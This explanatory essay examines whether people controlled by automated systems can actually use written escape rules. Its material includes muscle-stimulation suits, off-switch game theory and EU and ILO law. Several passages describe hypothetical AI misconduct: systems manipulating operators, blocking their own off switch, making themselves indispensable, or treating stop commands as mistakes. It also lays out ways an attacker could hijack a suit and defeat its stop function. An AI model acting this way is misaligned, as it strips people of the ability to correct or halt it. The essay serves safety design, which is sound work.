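# Can a person override an automated system that is controlling them? Written escape rules and the ability to use them

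## What it means for a machine to control a person, and what an escape rule is

Automated systems now direct some of what people do, as well as following their instructions. A car can turn its own steering wheel, and experimental clothing can contract the wearer's muscles. Many such systems come with an "escape rule", a written provision that says when and how the person may stop, disobey or leave the system. It appears in manuals and legal texts under names such as "override", "stop function" and "right of withdrawal". The "controlled person" is the one whose movements, tasks or information the system directs.

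An escape rule permits a person to override the system, but it does not ensure that they can do so when the system acts against them. A single case in which someone has permission but cannot use it is enough to show the difference.

*Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho, Nith and colleagues, 2025) describes a suit that moves the wearer's limbs by electrical muscle stimulation, in which small currents through the skin make muscles contract. The wearer asks aloud for help with, say, opening an unfamiliar window. A camera in a pair of glasses records the scene, an AI model works out which joints should move, and a voice reads out the plan. The current starts once the wearer agrees. She may stop it at any time by saying "EMS stop" or by moving against the stimulation. *When AI Meets Muscle*, an account from the laboratory's own university, the University of Chicago, stresses that the system acts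 only when the wearer invites it to and that she can interrupt at every step.

If her hand starts doing something she did not ask for, she first has to notice. This can be hard because the suit is meant to make movements that the wearer does not know how to make. In one demonstration, the suit repeatedly gripped and twisted the cap of a pill bottle. This was the wrong technique for that bottle, but a wearer who had never seen such a cap could easily have thought it was right. If she does notice, she has to decide to stop the hand rather than wait to see what it does, and then speak or push back before the movement does harm.

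After that, she depends on the system to detect her attempt to stop it. The microphone in the glasses has to pick up her voice, and the software has to detect the wake word "EMS" before it transcribes anything, so in the published design, saying only "stop!" might have no effect. If she pushes back instead, the body tracker has to detect that the joint is moving the wrong way. Ho and colleagues sensibly run these controls in a separate process to keep them always available, but that process still depends on the microphone and the tracker.

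### The controlled person and the supervisor

Most writing about human control of machines concerns someone other than the person the machine acts on. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares American policy on autonomous weapons with policy on autonomous vehicles. It distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine's decision, from indirect control, which is the trust one can have in the machine's performance. In the weapons policy, the human in control is a commander or operator, and the weapon is aimed at other people.

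The phrase "human in the loop" suggests the same picture. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) explains that a human in the loop takes an active part in the system's work, a human on the loop supervises and steps in only when necessary, and a system with its human out of the loop runs without intervention. The paper's own contribution is a mathematical model in which the machine is a program that pauses at certain points, sends a person a question and continues with the answer. In the most limited version, which the paper calls trivial monitoring, the person can only let the program run or halt it. The person halts it by writing an emergency-stop symbol, which makes the machine stop at once and produce no output.

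That symbol is an idealized escape rule. In the model, it stops the program by definition, and stopping is harmless because a halted program outputs nothing. A person controlled by a real machine cannot count on either. Chiodo and colleagues warn that a real machine may ignore the person's answers or even invert them, and stopping can be dangerous, as when a car halts in the fast lane. A real escape rule therefore needs a safe state to stop in, meaning a condition that the system can enter at any time without serious harm to the person.

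The larger difference is that a supervisor is outside the system and can, at least in principle, check it against something it does not affect, whereas a controlled person has to judge a system that acts on their own body, livelihood or information. The system may be moving the hand that the person needs to switch it off. A worker who disobeys the scheduling software may lose the shift, and a driver who doubts the navigation may have no other map to check it against.

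The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, shows how easily the two positions can be confused. It groups military target selection, senior engineers who must approve AI-assisted code, and drivers who followed their GPS into rivers under the topic of humans having the final say. It uses the drivers to illustrate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own contrary evidence. Engineers can suffer from automation bias too, but unlike the drivers, they are not physically endangered by the output they accept.

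The controlled person is better placed in some respects. One participant in the Chicago tests said that bodily intuition helps a person notice errors right away, and Ho and colleagues found that people could spot deliberately wrong instructions, re-prompt the system and finish the task. New Atlas' *AI suit teaches you new skills by taking control of your muscles* called this a promising sign that humans can stay genuinely in the loop. That may be true for mistakes, but the experimenters planted the errors in tasks whose goal the participants knew, and nobody was trying to hide the errors from them.

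A person also needs less skill to escape than to supervise well. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a published catalogue of ways to put humans in the loop includes none in which the human aborts the task instead of correcting it. Correcting a machine requires being about as good at the task as the machine is, while aborting only requires seeing that something is wrong. For example, the suit's wearer can decide she wants control of her arm back without knowing how the window opens.

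### Four kinds of control

Control of the body is the most literal kind. In *Hand by Hand* (Xiang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a language model guided learners' forearms on the control stick of a flight simulator. The everyday example of vehicle control is automated lane-keeping, which turns the steering wheel. A delivery platform controls work when its software assigns a courier the next job and the time allowed for it. AI managers, and AI agents that hire people for errands, extend this arrangement. Control of information works only by shaping what a person believes, as satellite navigation did for the drivers in the river.

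Physical control by a machine and pressure from a job can overlap in practice. *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing device that moves a typist's hands off the keyboard to enforce rest breaks, and a hypothetical case in which an employer overrides the break intervals because a deadline is close. The typist would then be under the device's physical control and under pressure from the job not to object.

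Control also varies in force. Mueller and colleagues describe a range from subtle prompting, where the person still makes the final decision, to interventions that are difficult or impossible to resist in the moment. Xiang and colleagues deliberately chose the gentle end. They designed the stimulation as a suggestion, so that a learner whose arm the system nudges forward can still pull the stick back. In *What if AI could move your hand?*, Min (2026) reported on Human Operator, a wearable that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built at a hackathon. The team's own page, *We gave AI a body*, describes the whole process from spoken request to electrical pulse but mentions no way to stop it. The device may well have one, and a prototype that briefly moves a finger or a wrist may not need an elaborate one. Still, the omission suggests that the escape rule was not the designers'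 main concern.

Mueller and colleagues recommend a kill-switch for every such system, and call it a "relatively easy first step" towards a right to object. The hardware is probably easy, but their own examples show why it is only a first step, because a worker who fears losing the job is not really free to press the switch. A switch that a person can't use can even leave them worse off than having no switch. The Straits Times column uses the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the human who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. If the suit's wearer injures a bystander, her freedom to say "stop" will count against her, whether or not saying it would have helped.

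### Faults and malicious overrides

It matters whether the hand misbehaves because of a fault or a malicious override. A fault is an unintended failure, such as the model misreading the window or an electrode slipping. In a malicious override, the system, or an attacker who has taken it over, acts against the person's will in order to harm them or use them to harm others.

Both halves of that definition are necessary, because plenty of benign systems also act against a person's will. Lane-keeping does this to a drowsy driver, and Mueller and colleagues raise the possibility of devices that physically prevent compulsive behaviour in people who want to change. A malicious system differs in its aim, which the person wearing the suit cannot observe, since an unwanted tug of the arm feels the same whatever the reason for it.

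"In order to harm" also does not require hatred or a mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is about far larger disasters, but its distinction between a system whose objectives have diverged from its designers' intentions and harmful use by people applies here too. The paper notes that misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended. The employer who resets the break device, for example, does so without breaking or hacking anything. The paper also argues that a system could come to treat its continued operation as a means to some other goal, depending on the system and its constraints. Such a system might block its own off switch without any hostility towards the person trying to use it.

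When a person uses an escape rule, what they can still trust depends on which of these two sources is involved. If an outsider has taken over, the maker and the operator are still on the person's side and can revoke access, send a warning or cut the service. The attacker also may not have reached every component. If the harmful aims belong to the system itself, everything its software handles is suspect, including its spoken explanations and any message confirming that it has stopped. The person can then trust only parts that the software cannot control, such as a plug or a mechanical release.

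New Atlas notes that a suit able to move its wearer could, in theory, be hijacked. The risk is theoretical, so what a hijacker could do has to be inferred from how such devices work. In both prototypes, the instruction to move a hand passes through a good deal of equipment that the wearer never sees, which gives a hijacker more than one place to interfere. MIT Media Lab's *Human Operator* states that the students' device gets its commands through the programming interface of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the Chicago suit calls a model from OpenAI.

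An attacker can choose the moment. A fault in the suit comes when it comes, whereas someone with access to the camera can wait until the wearer is holding a knife or standing at a mitre saw. (Cutting vegetables and using a mitre saw are both among the tasks for which Ho and colleagues had their system write instructions.)

When the suit makes an accidental error, its movement may not match the one it announced, and the mismatch is a clue that something is wrong. An attacker who controls both the announcement and the movement can hide this clue by announcing a plausible but dangerous movement, or by departing from the announced movement too slightly for the wearer to feel.

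An attacker can also target the switch. If the word "stop" has to go through the glasses' microphone, an attacker who controls the microphone can block it. The inverted response that Chiodo and colleagues mention would be worse, because the stimulation would get stronger each time the wearer asked for it to end.

An attacker can also imitate a legitimate command, for example by using the familiar voice to ask the wearer to hold still for recalibration, or by sending a courier an order in the employer's name. The suit's confirmation step does little against this, because the wearer can only confirm what the voice tells her.

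A fault can do some of these things by chance. A broken microphone, for example, blocks a spoken stop command just as a hijacked one does. But safety arguments for machines often assume that two unrelated failures are unlikely to happen together, and an attacker can cause both at once. Evidence that people cope with faults therefore gives less support to the claim that they would cope with an attack.

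### The four stages of escape

Like the wearer, a person controlled by any of these systems can escape only if they recognise that the system is acting against them, decide to refuse, and act in time, and if their action then takes effect. The escape rule fails if any of these stages fails. For example, a driver who trusts a wrong map has no reason to use the off switch, even if it works perfectly. A wearer may understand exactly what is happening and still be unable to stop the system because its microphone no longer picks up commands.

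Chiodo and colleagues cite a similar list, which Sterz and colleagues drew up in 2024 for people who oversee AI. An effective overseer understands the system, has the self-control to act on their own judgement, has the power to intervene, and has intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. Intentions are a serious worry with supervisors, who may be indifferent or corrupt, but much less so with controlled people, who mostly do not want to be hurt. For controlled people, the power to intervene needs to be split into acting in time and having the action work, because either can fail without the other and an attacker can target either.

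The kinds of control also tend to interfere with an override at different stages. Control of information interferes with recognition, since the system supplies the evidence that the person would use to judge it. When a system controls someone's work, the person may see what is happening and still not dare to refuse. In a vehicle, the person has little time to act. Control of the body can prevent the action itself, when an external electric current is already contracting the muscles needed to resist.

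At each stage, a designer can rely on the person's judgement in the moment or on a pre-committed rule. With judgement, the person decides during the event whether to override, based on what they can see and feel. A pre-committed rule is a response that someone fixes before the event, and the person or the machine carries it out when its trigger occurs, whatever the person then thinks. For example, the suit's wearer might resolve in advance to say "EMS stop" at any movement that the voice has not announced, without considering whether the movement is helpful. She would then not have to decide during the event, when deciding is hardest. But she would sometimes halt a suit that was working properly (a false stop), and the rule would not protect her from an attacker who announces the movement first. If she used her judgement instead, she might notice that attack, or the voice might persuade her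 not to override. The designer therefore has to work out which of the four stages can be left to the person's judgement and which someone must fix beforehand.

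## How reliable the person has to be

Before leaving any stage of an escape to the person's judgement, a designer needs to know how good that judgement has to be. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) proves that a working off switch protects a person, on average, if the person never misses a case in which they should use it and if stopping is itself harmless enough. Hardly anyone could promise never to miss. But the proof requires this because it sets no limit on the harm a single miss can do, and the requirement is weaker when that harm is limited.

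### The shutdown problem and its three conditions

In Carey and Everitt's model, which they call a shutdown problem, the system first makes a decision, $D_1$, which can affect what the person sees and how they behave. The person then gives an instruction, $H$, where $H=0$ is a request to shut down. The system makes a second decision, $D_2$, which leads to $S$, where $S=0$ means that the system has shut down. $U$ is the value of the outcome for the person. The system's policy, $\pi$, is its complete plan for both decisions.

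The running example is a chatbot whose user may or may not like it. The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate her or respect her. She then says whether it should shut down, and it either obeys or does the opposite. If it respects her, she asks for shutdown when she wants it, but if it manipulates her, her request no longer matches her wishes.

The first of the three conditions is stop compliance, which Carey and Everitt call obedience:

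$$P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1$$

The notation $do(H=0)$ means that the instruction is set to "shut down", whatever the person would have said. Under this condition, the system is certain to shut down when it receives a stop request, even in situations where this person would not have made one. A weaker version, $P^{\pi}(H=0, S\neq 0)=0$, covers only the requests that the person actually makes, so a system could meet it by making sure that nobody ever asks it to shut down.

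The second condition is vigilance:

$$\text{if } E^{\pi}[U \mid pa^H] < E^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H], \text{ then } H=0$$

Here $pa^H$ stands for all the information the person has when giving the instruction, and $U_{S=0}$ is the outcome they would have had if the system had shut down. With probability one, the person must ask for shutdown whenever their evidence makes continuing a worse prospect than stopping.

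The third condition, caution, concerns what stopping would do to the person:

$$E^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$$

Zero is the neutral level. The system has to behave so that shutting it down would not, on average, leave the person below zero.

Together, the three conditions guarantee that $E^{\pi}[U] \geq 0$, so the person can expect to come out no worse than neutral. If continuing is a worse prospect than stopping when the person gives the instruction, vigilance means that the person asks for shutdown, and stop compliance means that the system shuts down, so $U$ equals $U_{S=0}$. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good a prospect as stopping. In every situation, therefore, the person can expect to do at least as well as they would have done by stopping. Averaging over all the situations gives $E^{\pi}[U] \geq E^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]$, and caution means that the right-hand side is at least zero.

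The guarantee is an average over what the person can observe, so even a perfectly vigilant person can get hurt. If attacks are rare and one gives no sign, continuing may still be the better choice, and a vigilant person will let the attack run.

In another respect, vigilance is a stronger requirement than it seems, because the expectations in the formula depend on $\pi$, the policy the system actually follows, not on what the person believes about it. Suppose an attacker takes over the muscle-stimulation suit from the previous section and makes its voice announce something harmless every time. A wearer who trusts the voice will calculate the wrong expectation. To count as vigilant, she would have to give the announcement only as much weight as it deserves when an attacker controls the suit, and she could hardly do that without already suspecting the attack.

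### What goes wrong when one condition fails

Without stop compliance, noticing the danger doesn't help, as with the suit whose microphone has failed. Carey and Everitt point out that even switching off an advanced system may not stop its work, because it may have handed that work to other programs. Ideally, they write, a system that shuts down should stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to the user.

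An example in their appendix shows what happens when only vigilance is missing. An AI system can manipulate its operator, who prefers shutdown half the time. Without manipulation, the operator asks for shutdown exactly when they prefer it. After manipulation, they sometimes fail to ask, and they lose 4 each time that happens. The designers have used utility indifference, a method that adjusts the system's reward so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a shutdown. The system shuts down whenever the operator asks. But it makes its first decision as though no stop request were coming, so it has no reason to protect the operator's ability to make one, and in this example it earns more reward by manipulating them. The operator's expected outcome is −1/4, which is worse than if the system had simply shut down.

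Without caution, a system can make itself so hard to do without that switching it off would be worse than keeping it. A household assistant might gradually take over its owner's passwords, payments and door locks and keep no copy that she can use. Living with it might then be worth −5 to her, and switching it off −10. It would shut down if she asked, and she is vigilant, so she correctly doesn't ask. Both conditions hold, but she is still worse off than if she had never installed it. This can happen without anyone intending it, but a malicious system could also do it deliberately and would then have no need to tamper with the switch.

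### Why a single lapse breaks the guarantee

The requirement that the person be perfectly vigilant comes from a theorem about whether the person is in control. Carey and Everitt use a test called non-obstruction, from the AI researcher Alexander Turner. The test covers a range of values the person might have held, each paired with the change it would make to the person's behaviour. A policy is non-obstructive if, under every one of them, the person would do at least as well with the system running as with it shut down.

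A change preserves vigilance if it causes no lapse where there was none before. The theorem is that a policy is non-obstructive for all such changes if and only if it is stop-compliant and ensures vigilance. The proof of one direction repeats the proof above for each new set of values. The other direction explains the "probability one".

Suppose that, with some small probability $q$, the system keeps running in a situation where the person should have asked it to stop and did not. Now imagine a second person who behaves the same way but suffers an additional loss $\alpha$ in exactly those situations. The additional loss lowers this person's expected outcome by $q\alpha$ if the system runs, but has no effect if it is shut down. However small $q$ is, a large enough $\alpha$ makes running the system worse than stopping it. If the chance of a lapse is one in a million and the loss is 10 million,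 the expected outcome falls by 10. A similar argument applies to a system that would ignore even one stop request that nobody has yet made.

A system could instead work out for itself when to shut down, whatever the person says. Carey and Everitt call such a system shutdown aligned, and they show that shutdown alignment and caution together also guarantee a non-negative expected outcome. The chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she says is an example, because it still shuts down when she truly wants it to. If she wants it to do as she says, however, her expected outcome falls to −1, compared with 0 under shutdown. Shutdown alignment works only as long as the system has her values right and acts on them, so it is useless against a malicious override.

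### Vigilance depends on values the designer doesn't know

Carey and Everitt admit a serious obstacle to using their definitions directly. Vigilance and caution both refer to $U$, the person's true values, which the designer does not know. A designer who knew them could build a system that simply pursued them, and would have much less need for a stop instruction. The paper's algorithm has the same problem. It is sound because it chooses the best-performing policy only from those that meet all three conditions, but someone has to supply the probability that the person will lapse under each policy.

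Some methods can partly substitute for full vigilance and caution. To support vigilance, Carey and Everitt suggest AI advisers that debate a plan, systems trained to explain the consequences of what they propose, and tools that look inside a model for signs of lying. For caution, a designer can penalise effects that are large or hard to reverse, without knowing precisely what the person values. Carey and Everitt expect that some of these methods will not provide certainty.

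A rule that defines manipulation and forbids it still leaves the system able to use any form the definition omits. A system that gains by manipulating people will tend to find the nearest form that nobody has ruled out, and a hostile one could search the definition for gaps.

The post *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* proposes a measure with a related loophole. It tries to measure how far an AI lets a person correct it, roughly by how much the AI's later behaviour can depend on what the person does. In *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, the commenter tailcalled pointed out that an AI could score well by responding only to instructions that no human would ever give, or by doing the reverse of whatever the person specified. The reply to this, and to the objection about defining manipulation, was that the proposal measures one aspect of the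 problem and was never meant as a solution.

That is a fair defence of a measure, but it doesn't help the designer. Carey and Everitt's definition avoids the loophole because it contains no list of tricks. Anything that keeps the person from asking when they should counts as a failure of vigilance, including tricks that nobody has thought of yet. But only someone who knew the person's true values could check whether the condition holds.

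### Why a system might ignore an error-prone person

So far, stop compliance has been an assumption. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its own off switch working. In their game, a robot has a plan whose value to the person, $U_a$, it doesn't know for certain. It can act at once and bypass the person, propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's only goal is the person's benefit. Its incentive to wait is

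$$\Delta = E[\pi^H(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{E[U_a], 0\}$$

where $\pi^H(U_a)$ is the probability that the person lets a plan of that value go ahead. In words, it is the value of letting the person decide minus the value of the robot's own best guess.

If the person is perfectly rational, meaning that they allow exactly the plans that are good for them, $\Delta$ is never negative. It is strictly positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad. As a made-up example, suppose a plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 on average. Waiting for a rational person is worth 9, because the person blocks the bad cases. But if the person also blocks 30% of the good cases by mistake, waiting is worth only 6.3, and the person is better off on average if the robot bypasses the switch.

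Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a big red off switch would be irresponsible in a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They show that a robot that is certain what the person wants has a reason to wait for the person's decision only if the person is perfectly rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too unsure will keep asking and be too inefficient to be useful.

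Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model people who make mistakes as "noisily rational". A person allows a plan with probability $1/(1+e^{-U_a/\beta})$, where $U_a$ is the plan's value to them and a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. They allow a plan that harms them by $\beta$ about 27% of the time, but one that harms them five times as much less than 1% of the time. It may be reasonable to assume that people rarely make serious mistakes when the harm is easy to see. But an attacker has every reason to make the most harmful plan look the most ordinary, so the model is a poor guide to how often someone would catch a malicious override.

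*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to a series of orders. The person knows what they want, and the robot doesn't but can learn it from the orders. The best possible robot follows every order if and only if the person is rational. If the person is error-prone, a robot that acts on what it infers they want can do better than one that follows orders literally, and the more error-prone the person, the larger the eventual gain. In the long run, such a robot follows only the orders that are in fact the best choice.

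This is a serious problem for an escape rule, because the robot may classify an order to stop as a mistake. Milli and colleagues show that if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot complies less than it should and can do worse than one that always complies. If the suit's software didn't account for pain, for example, it would treat a wearer who shouted "stop" in the middle of a useful movement as irrational. Adding irrelevant factors to the model does much less damage and makes the robot comply more.

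They also propose a check in which the robot complies with every order for an initial period. If the model it is learning would often have rejected a first order, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep complying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience". The case for complying is even stronger when a controlled person asks to stop and the system has a safe state, because wrongly stopping then loses one run, while wrongly continuing can lead to whatever the person was trying to prevent.

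Both papers assume that the machine and the person share a goal, and the machine's incentive to comply depends on that. In a malicious override, the system learns from a press of the switch that the person has noticed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that even a well-meaning machine may prefer to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide, if it can learn about the person's wishes in some other way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) takes this to mean that deference depends on where the machine gets its information as well as on how well calibrated it is.

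### When the person sees only part of the situation

The original off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They found that even when the person is perfectly rational and the machine shares their goals, the machine sometimes does best by bypassing the person.

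Their example is an assistant that deletes files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant can detect which version its code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code that matches is worth 3 on the old version and 5 on the new. Old code on the new version fails harmlessly and is worth -1, while new code on the old version crashes the computer and is worth -5. If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The user reasons correctly in both cases, but she can't see which code she is approving.

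Garber and colleagues prove that if the person's information includes everything useful in the machine's, the machine can always defer to them without doing worse. It never needs to defer if the reverse is true. Between those extremes, giving the person more information can make the best machine defer less often. So a designer can't assume that a better display for the controlled person will also make a well-meaning system more likely to stop when they tell it to.

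More recent work also considers the burden of asking and overseeing. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the person and the AI each have information that the other lacks. When the choice is simply on or off, an AI that asks for approval in every case can do worse than one that asks only when its own information suggests that stopping may be right. A person who can't tell the cases apart has to give the same answer to all of them, and so shuts down good proposals along with bad ones. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also treats human attention as scarce, and studies when to call on it rather than how to infer what the person wants. Both approaches let the AI partly decide when to ask, which is sensible for an honest system but gives a malicious one an easy way to avoid scrutiny.

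Other researchers have tried to make systems obey a command to stop without relying on the system's assessment of the person. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) sets out a small group of goals that guarantee this in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. It counts an off switch as functional only if the system actually turns off after waiting for the person and receiving "off". *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to modify almost any goal so that the system accepts updates and interruptions in the middle of an action. The method worked in simple grid worlds and, through prompts, in language models. These properties would be valuable in a system that keeps them, but an attacker who replaces the software removes them. Even while they last, the person has to notice when to ask the system to stop.

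### How often is often enough

Carey and Everitt's theorem requires certainty because it sets no limit on the loss a lapse can cause. A real system usually has a worst case, and once a designer puts a figure on that loss, the person no longer has to be perfectly reliable. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose a system is malicious on any given run with probability $p$. A sound run is worth $b$ to the person, a malicious run that nobody stops costs them $L$, and stopping is worth 0. The person stops a share $v$ of malicious runs and a share $f$ of sound ones, so $f$ is the rate of false stops. The expected value of a run is

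$$(1-p)(1-f)b - p(1-v)L$$

The first part is the benefit from sound runs that the person allows to finish, and the second is the harm from malicious runs that they miss. Using the system is better than leaving it off only if the total is above zero, which means that

$$v > 1 - \frac{(1-p)(1-f)\,b}{pL}$$

If $p = 0.01$, $b = 1$, $L = 1000$ and $f = 0.05$, the benefit part is $0.99 \times 0.95 = 0.9405$ and the harm part is $10(1-v)$, so the person has to stop at least about 91% of malicious runs. As $L$ grows without limit, the required share approaches 100%, which is Carey and Everitt's condition again. Changing one number at a time gives the following.

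| Assumption changed | Share of malicious runs the person must stop |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| Loss of 10,000 instead of 1000 | 99% |
| Loss of 100 | 6% |
| One run in 10 is malicious | 99% |
| One run in 1000 is malicious | 5% |
| Person stops half of all sound runs | 95% |

The share of attacks a person must catch to break even depends heavily on how likely and how bad an attack is, and much less on how often the person stops the system by mistake. Even someone who halts half of all sound runs needs to catch only slightly more attacks, so a pre-committed rule that stops the system readily may be acceptable here.

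That holds only while stopping is harmless. If every stop does the person 10 units of harm, as it might in a moving vehicle, the required share rises from 91% to about 97%. Above about 16 units, no level of detection is good enough, because the combined harm from false stops and stops during attacks cancels the whole benefit. These figures quantify the condition of caution.

A switch can also improve a system greatly without making it worth using. With no stopping, the example gives an expected value of about −9 per run. A person who catches 90% of attacks raises that to −0.06, which is still slightly worse than leaving the system off. A designer who shows only that the escape rule reduces harm has therefore not shown that the person is safe enough with it.

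Breaking even on average is also a low standard when the loss is a serious injury. At the 91% threshold, roughly one run in a thousand ends in the full loss, which the small benefits of the other runs offset only in the average. A designer could instead set a maximum rate of harm. To limit unstopped attacks to one run in 100,000 with the same 1% chance of malice, the person would have to stop 99.9% of them.

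The formula also treats $v$ as a fixed property of the person, which is reasonable for faults but not for attacks. Suppose a wearer stops 99% of abrupt wrong movements and 60% of gradual ones. If nine faults in ten are abrupt, she stops about 95% of them and passes the 91% test. An attacker who knows this will use only gradual movements, which lowers the wearer's rate to 60% and gives each run an expected value of about −3. So $v$ should be the person's rate against the attack they are worst at stopping. An average over ordinary failures will usually be too high.

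## Writing the rule: trigger, authority, action and safe state

How many attacks a person stops depends partly on how much the rule leaves them to work out. "The user may override the system at any time" doesn't specify what should prompt an override, whether anyone can punish the user for it, what the user should press or say, or what happens to the user once the system has stopped. A usable escape rule settles these points beforehand by defining a trigger (the observable condition that brings the rule into force), giving the person authority to act, naming the action, and providing a safe state for the action to lead to.

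Several laws and standards contain some of these parts. A 1989 European directive on workplace safety, which is not about AI, comes closest to having all four.

### A trigger the person can observe

A trigger can refer to the state of the system ("if the system malfunctions") or to something the person can see ("if the car leaves its lane"). The European Union's AI Act mostly relies on the first kind. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the maker of a high-risk system to enable the people who oversee it to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output and watch for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". An engineer with a dashboard and a manual might be able to do this, but a controlled person often has neither. If a hijacked system behaved normally until the one harmful instruction, even the engineer would see no anomaly beforehand.

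The article also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, find this item out of place because automation bias is only one of many psychological effects that matter, along with exhaustion and poor motivation. Awareness of the bias is also no use as a trigger, because a driver can know that people trust maps too much and still have no particular reason to doubt the map they are using.

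Sterz and colleagues also notice that Article 14 mentions understanding the system's output but not its input. If someone has wrongly recorded in a scheduling system that a chemical store is ventilated, an instruction to fetch a drum from the store will look ordinary. The worker needs to know what the system has recorded about the room or, better, needs a gauge on the door that the system can't alter.

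Workplace safety law uses the second kind of trigger. The 1981 Convention 155 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, protects workers who leave a situation when they have reasonable justification to believe it presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. The worker does not have to be right or know the cause, so the trigger is the same whether the danger comes from a software fault, an intruder or a manager's order. This makes it much better suited to malicious overrides than a trigger that depends on diagnosing the system. In June 2026 the ILO adopted a similar right for people who get their work through apps, in Article 5 of *Convention No. 193*.

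The danger trigger still misses gradual harm. A scheduler that shortens a courier's breaks by a minute each week never creates an imminent danger on any particular day. Both conventions also refer only to danger to the worker's own life or health, but a malicious system may use the worker to harm somebody else. Article 8 of the 1989 directive, Directive 89/391, also covers workers who act to avert serious and imminent danger to other people when they cannot reach their superior.

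Compared with these, "at any time" has one real advantage, which is that nobody can argue afterwards that the condition wasn't met. A designer can keep that advantage by separating permission from instruction. The person may stop whenever they like, and there is also a short list of events at which they should stop without further thought. The events on the list have to be ones that the system can neither hide nor fake, such as the time on the person's own watch, pain, a locked door or an order to keep something from a colleague. (Letting the machine detect the trigger is another possibility, with problems of its own.)

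### Authority to act without permission or penalty

Article 14 allows the people "to whom human oversight is assigned" to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, or to stop the system. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, chooses these people. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to pick people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Workers whom the system directs are entitled to be told about it before it comes into use. Their employer can also make them overseers but does not have to.

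The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, divides power in a similar way. It covers people who get work through apps, such as food delivery couriers. The platform must employ enough people to oversee its automated decisions, give them authority to override those decisions, and not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. The courier has less power. She can demand an explanation, speak to a contact person and ask for a review, to which the platform must reply within two weeks. This process is reasonable for correcting an unfair pay deduction, but far too slow when the app has just sent her down a flooded road.

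The directive protects the courier from retaliation when she complains or uses the rights it gives her. If she can show facts that suggest the platform dismissed her for doing so, the platform must prove it had another reason. But disregarding an instruction is not one of those rights. Two other provisions come closer to what an escape rule needs. Platforms must not use automated systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers with an employment relationship. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account, so a scheduler can't lawfully cut off a courier on its own for disobeying.

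Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives the power to the person affected by the decision. They have a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision, though the human who intervenes works for the organisation that made it. Losing an account probably counts as a significant effect, but a single instruction to turn left may well not.

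An appointed overseer may have better information and less to lose, which is a reason to give the overseer the power to override. But the overseer may also have conflicting duties. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who must fill posts with the best candidates while making sure that the selection is fair. A dispatcher who must both meet delivery targets and halt unsafe deliveries has the same kind of conflict. The courier is on the flooded road herself and has no such conflict.

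Whether a worker needs permission matters most when communication fails or an attacker controls it. If a worker has to ask a supervisor through the same handset that issues the orders, an attacker can pose as the supervisor and refuse. Under Directive 89/391, workers who cannot reach a superior are expected to act using their own knowledge and whatever technical means they have. The employer may not disadvantage them for doing so unless they were careless or negligent. Convention 193 requires the worker to inform the platform without delay, but not to wait for a reply before leaving.

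Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand when they think they couldn't explain their decision well. Financial pressure can also deter people, even without formal discipline. Human Rights Watch reports in *EU* (2026) that bonuses, ratings and similar pressures had led some platform workers to accept orders for unsafe work. A rule that only forbids dismissal would not have helped them much, so the rule also has to protect pay, ratings and future assignments.

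### One action that always works

Emergency stops on industrial machines are the best-developed example of an escape action. The international standard, ISO 13850, requires that a single human action triggers the stop, that the function is available at all times, and that it overrides every other function. The machine cannot restart until someone resets the device by hand. Under the standard, an operator should also be able to press the stop without first thinking through the consequences.

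For vehicles, the override action is turning the wheel, which the driver would do anyway. UN Regulation No. 79, on steering, limits the effort needed to override lane-keeping to 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram bag. A numerical limit is more useful than a requirement that the driver be "able to override" the system, because an inspector can measure the force and a designer can check it against what a frail driver can manage.

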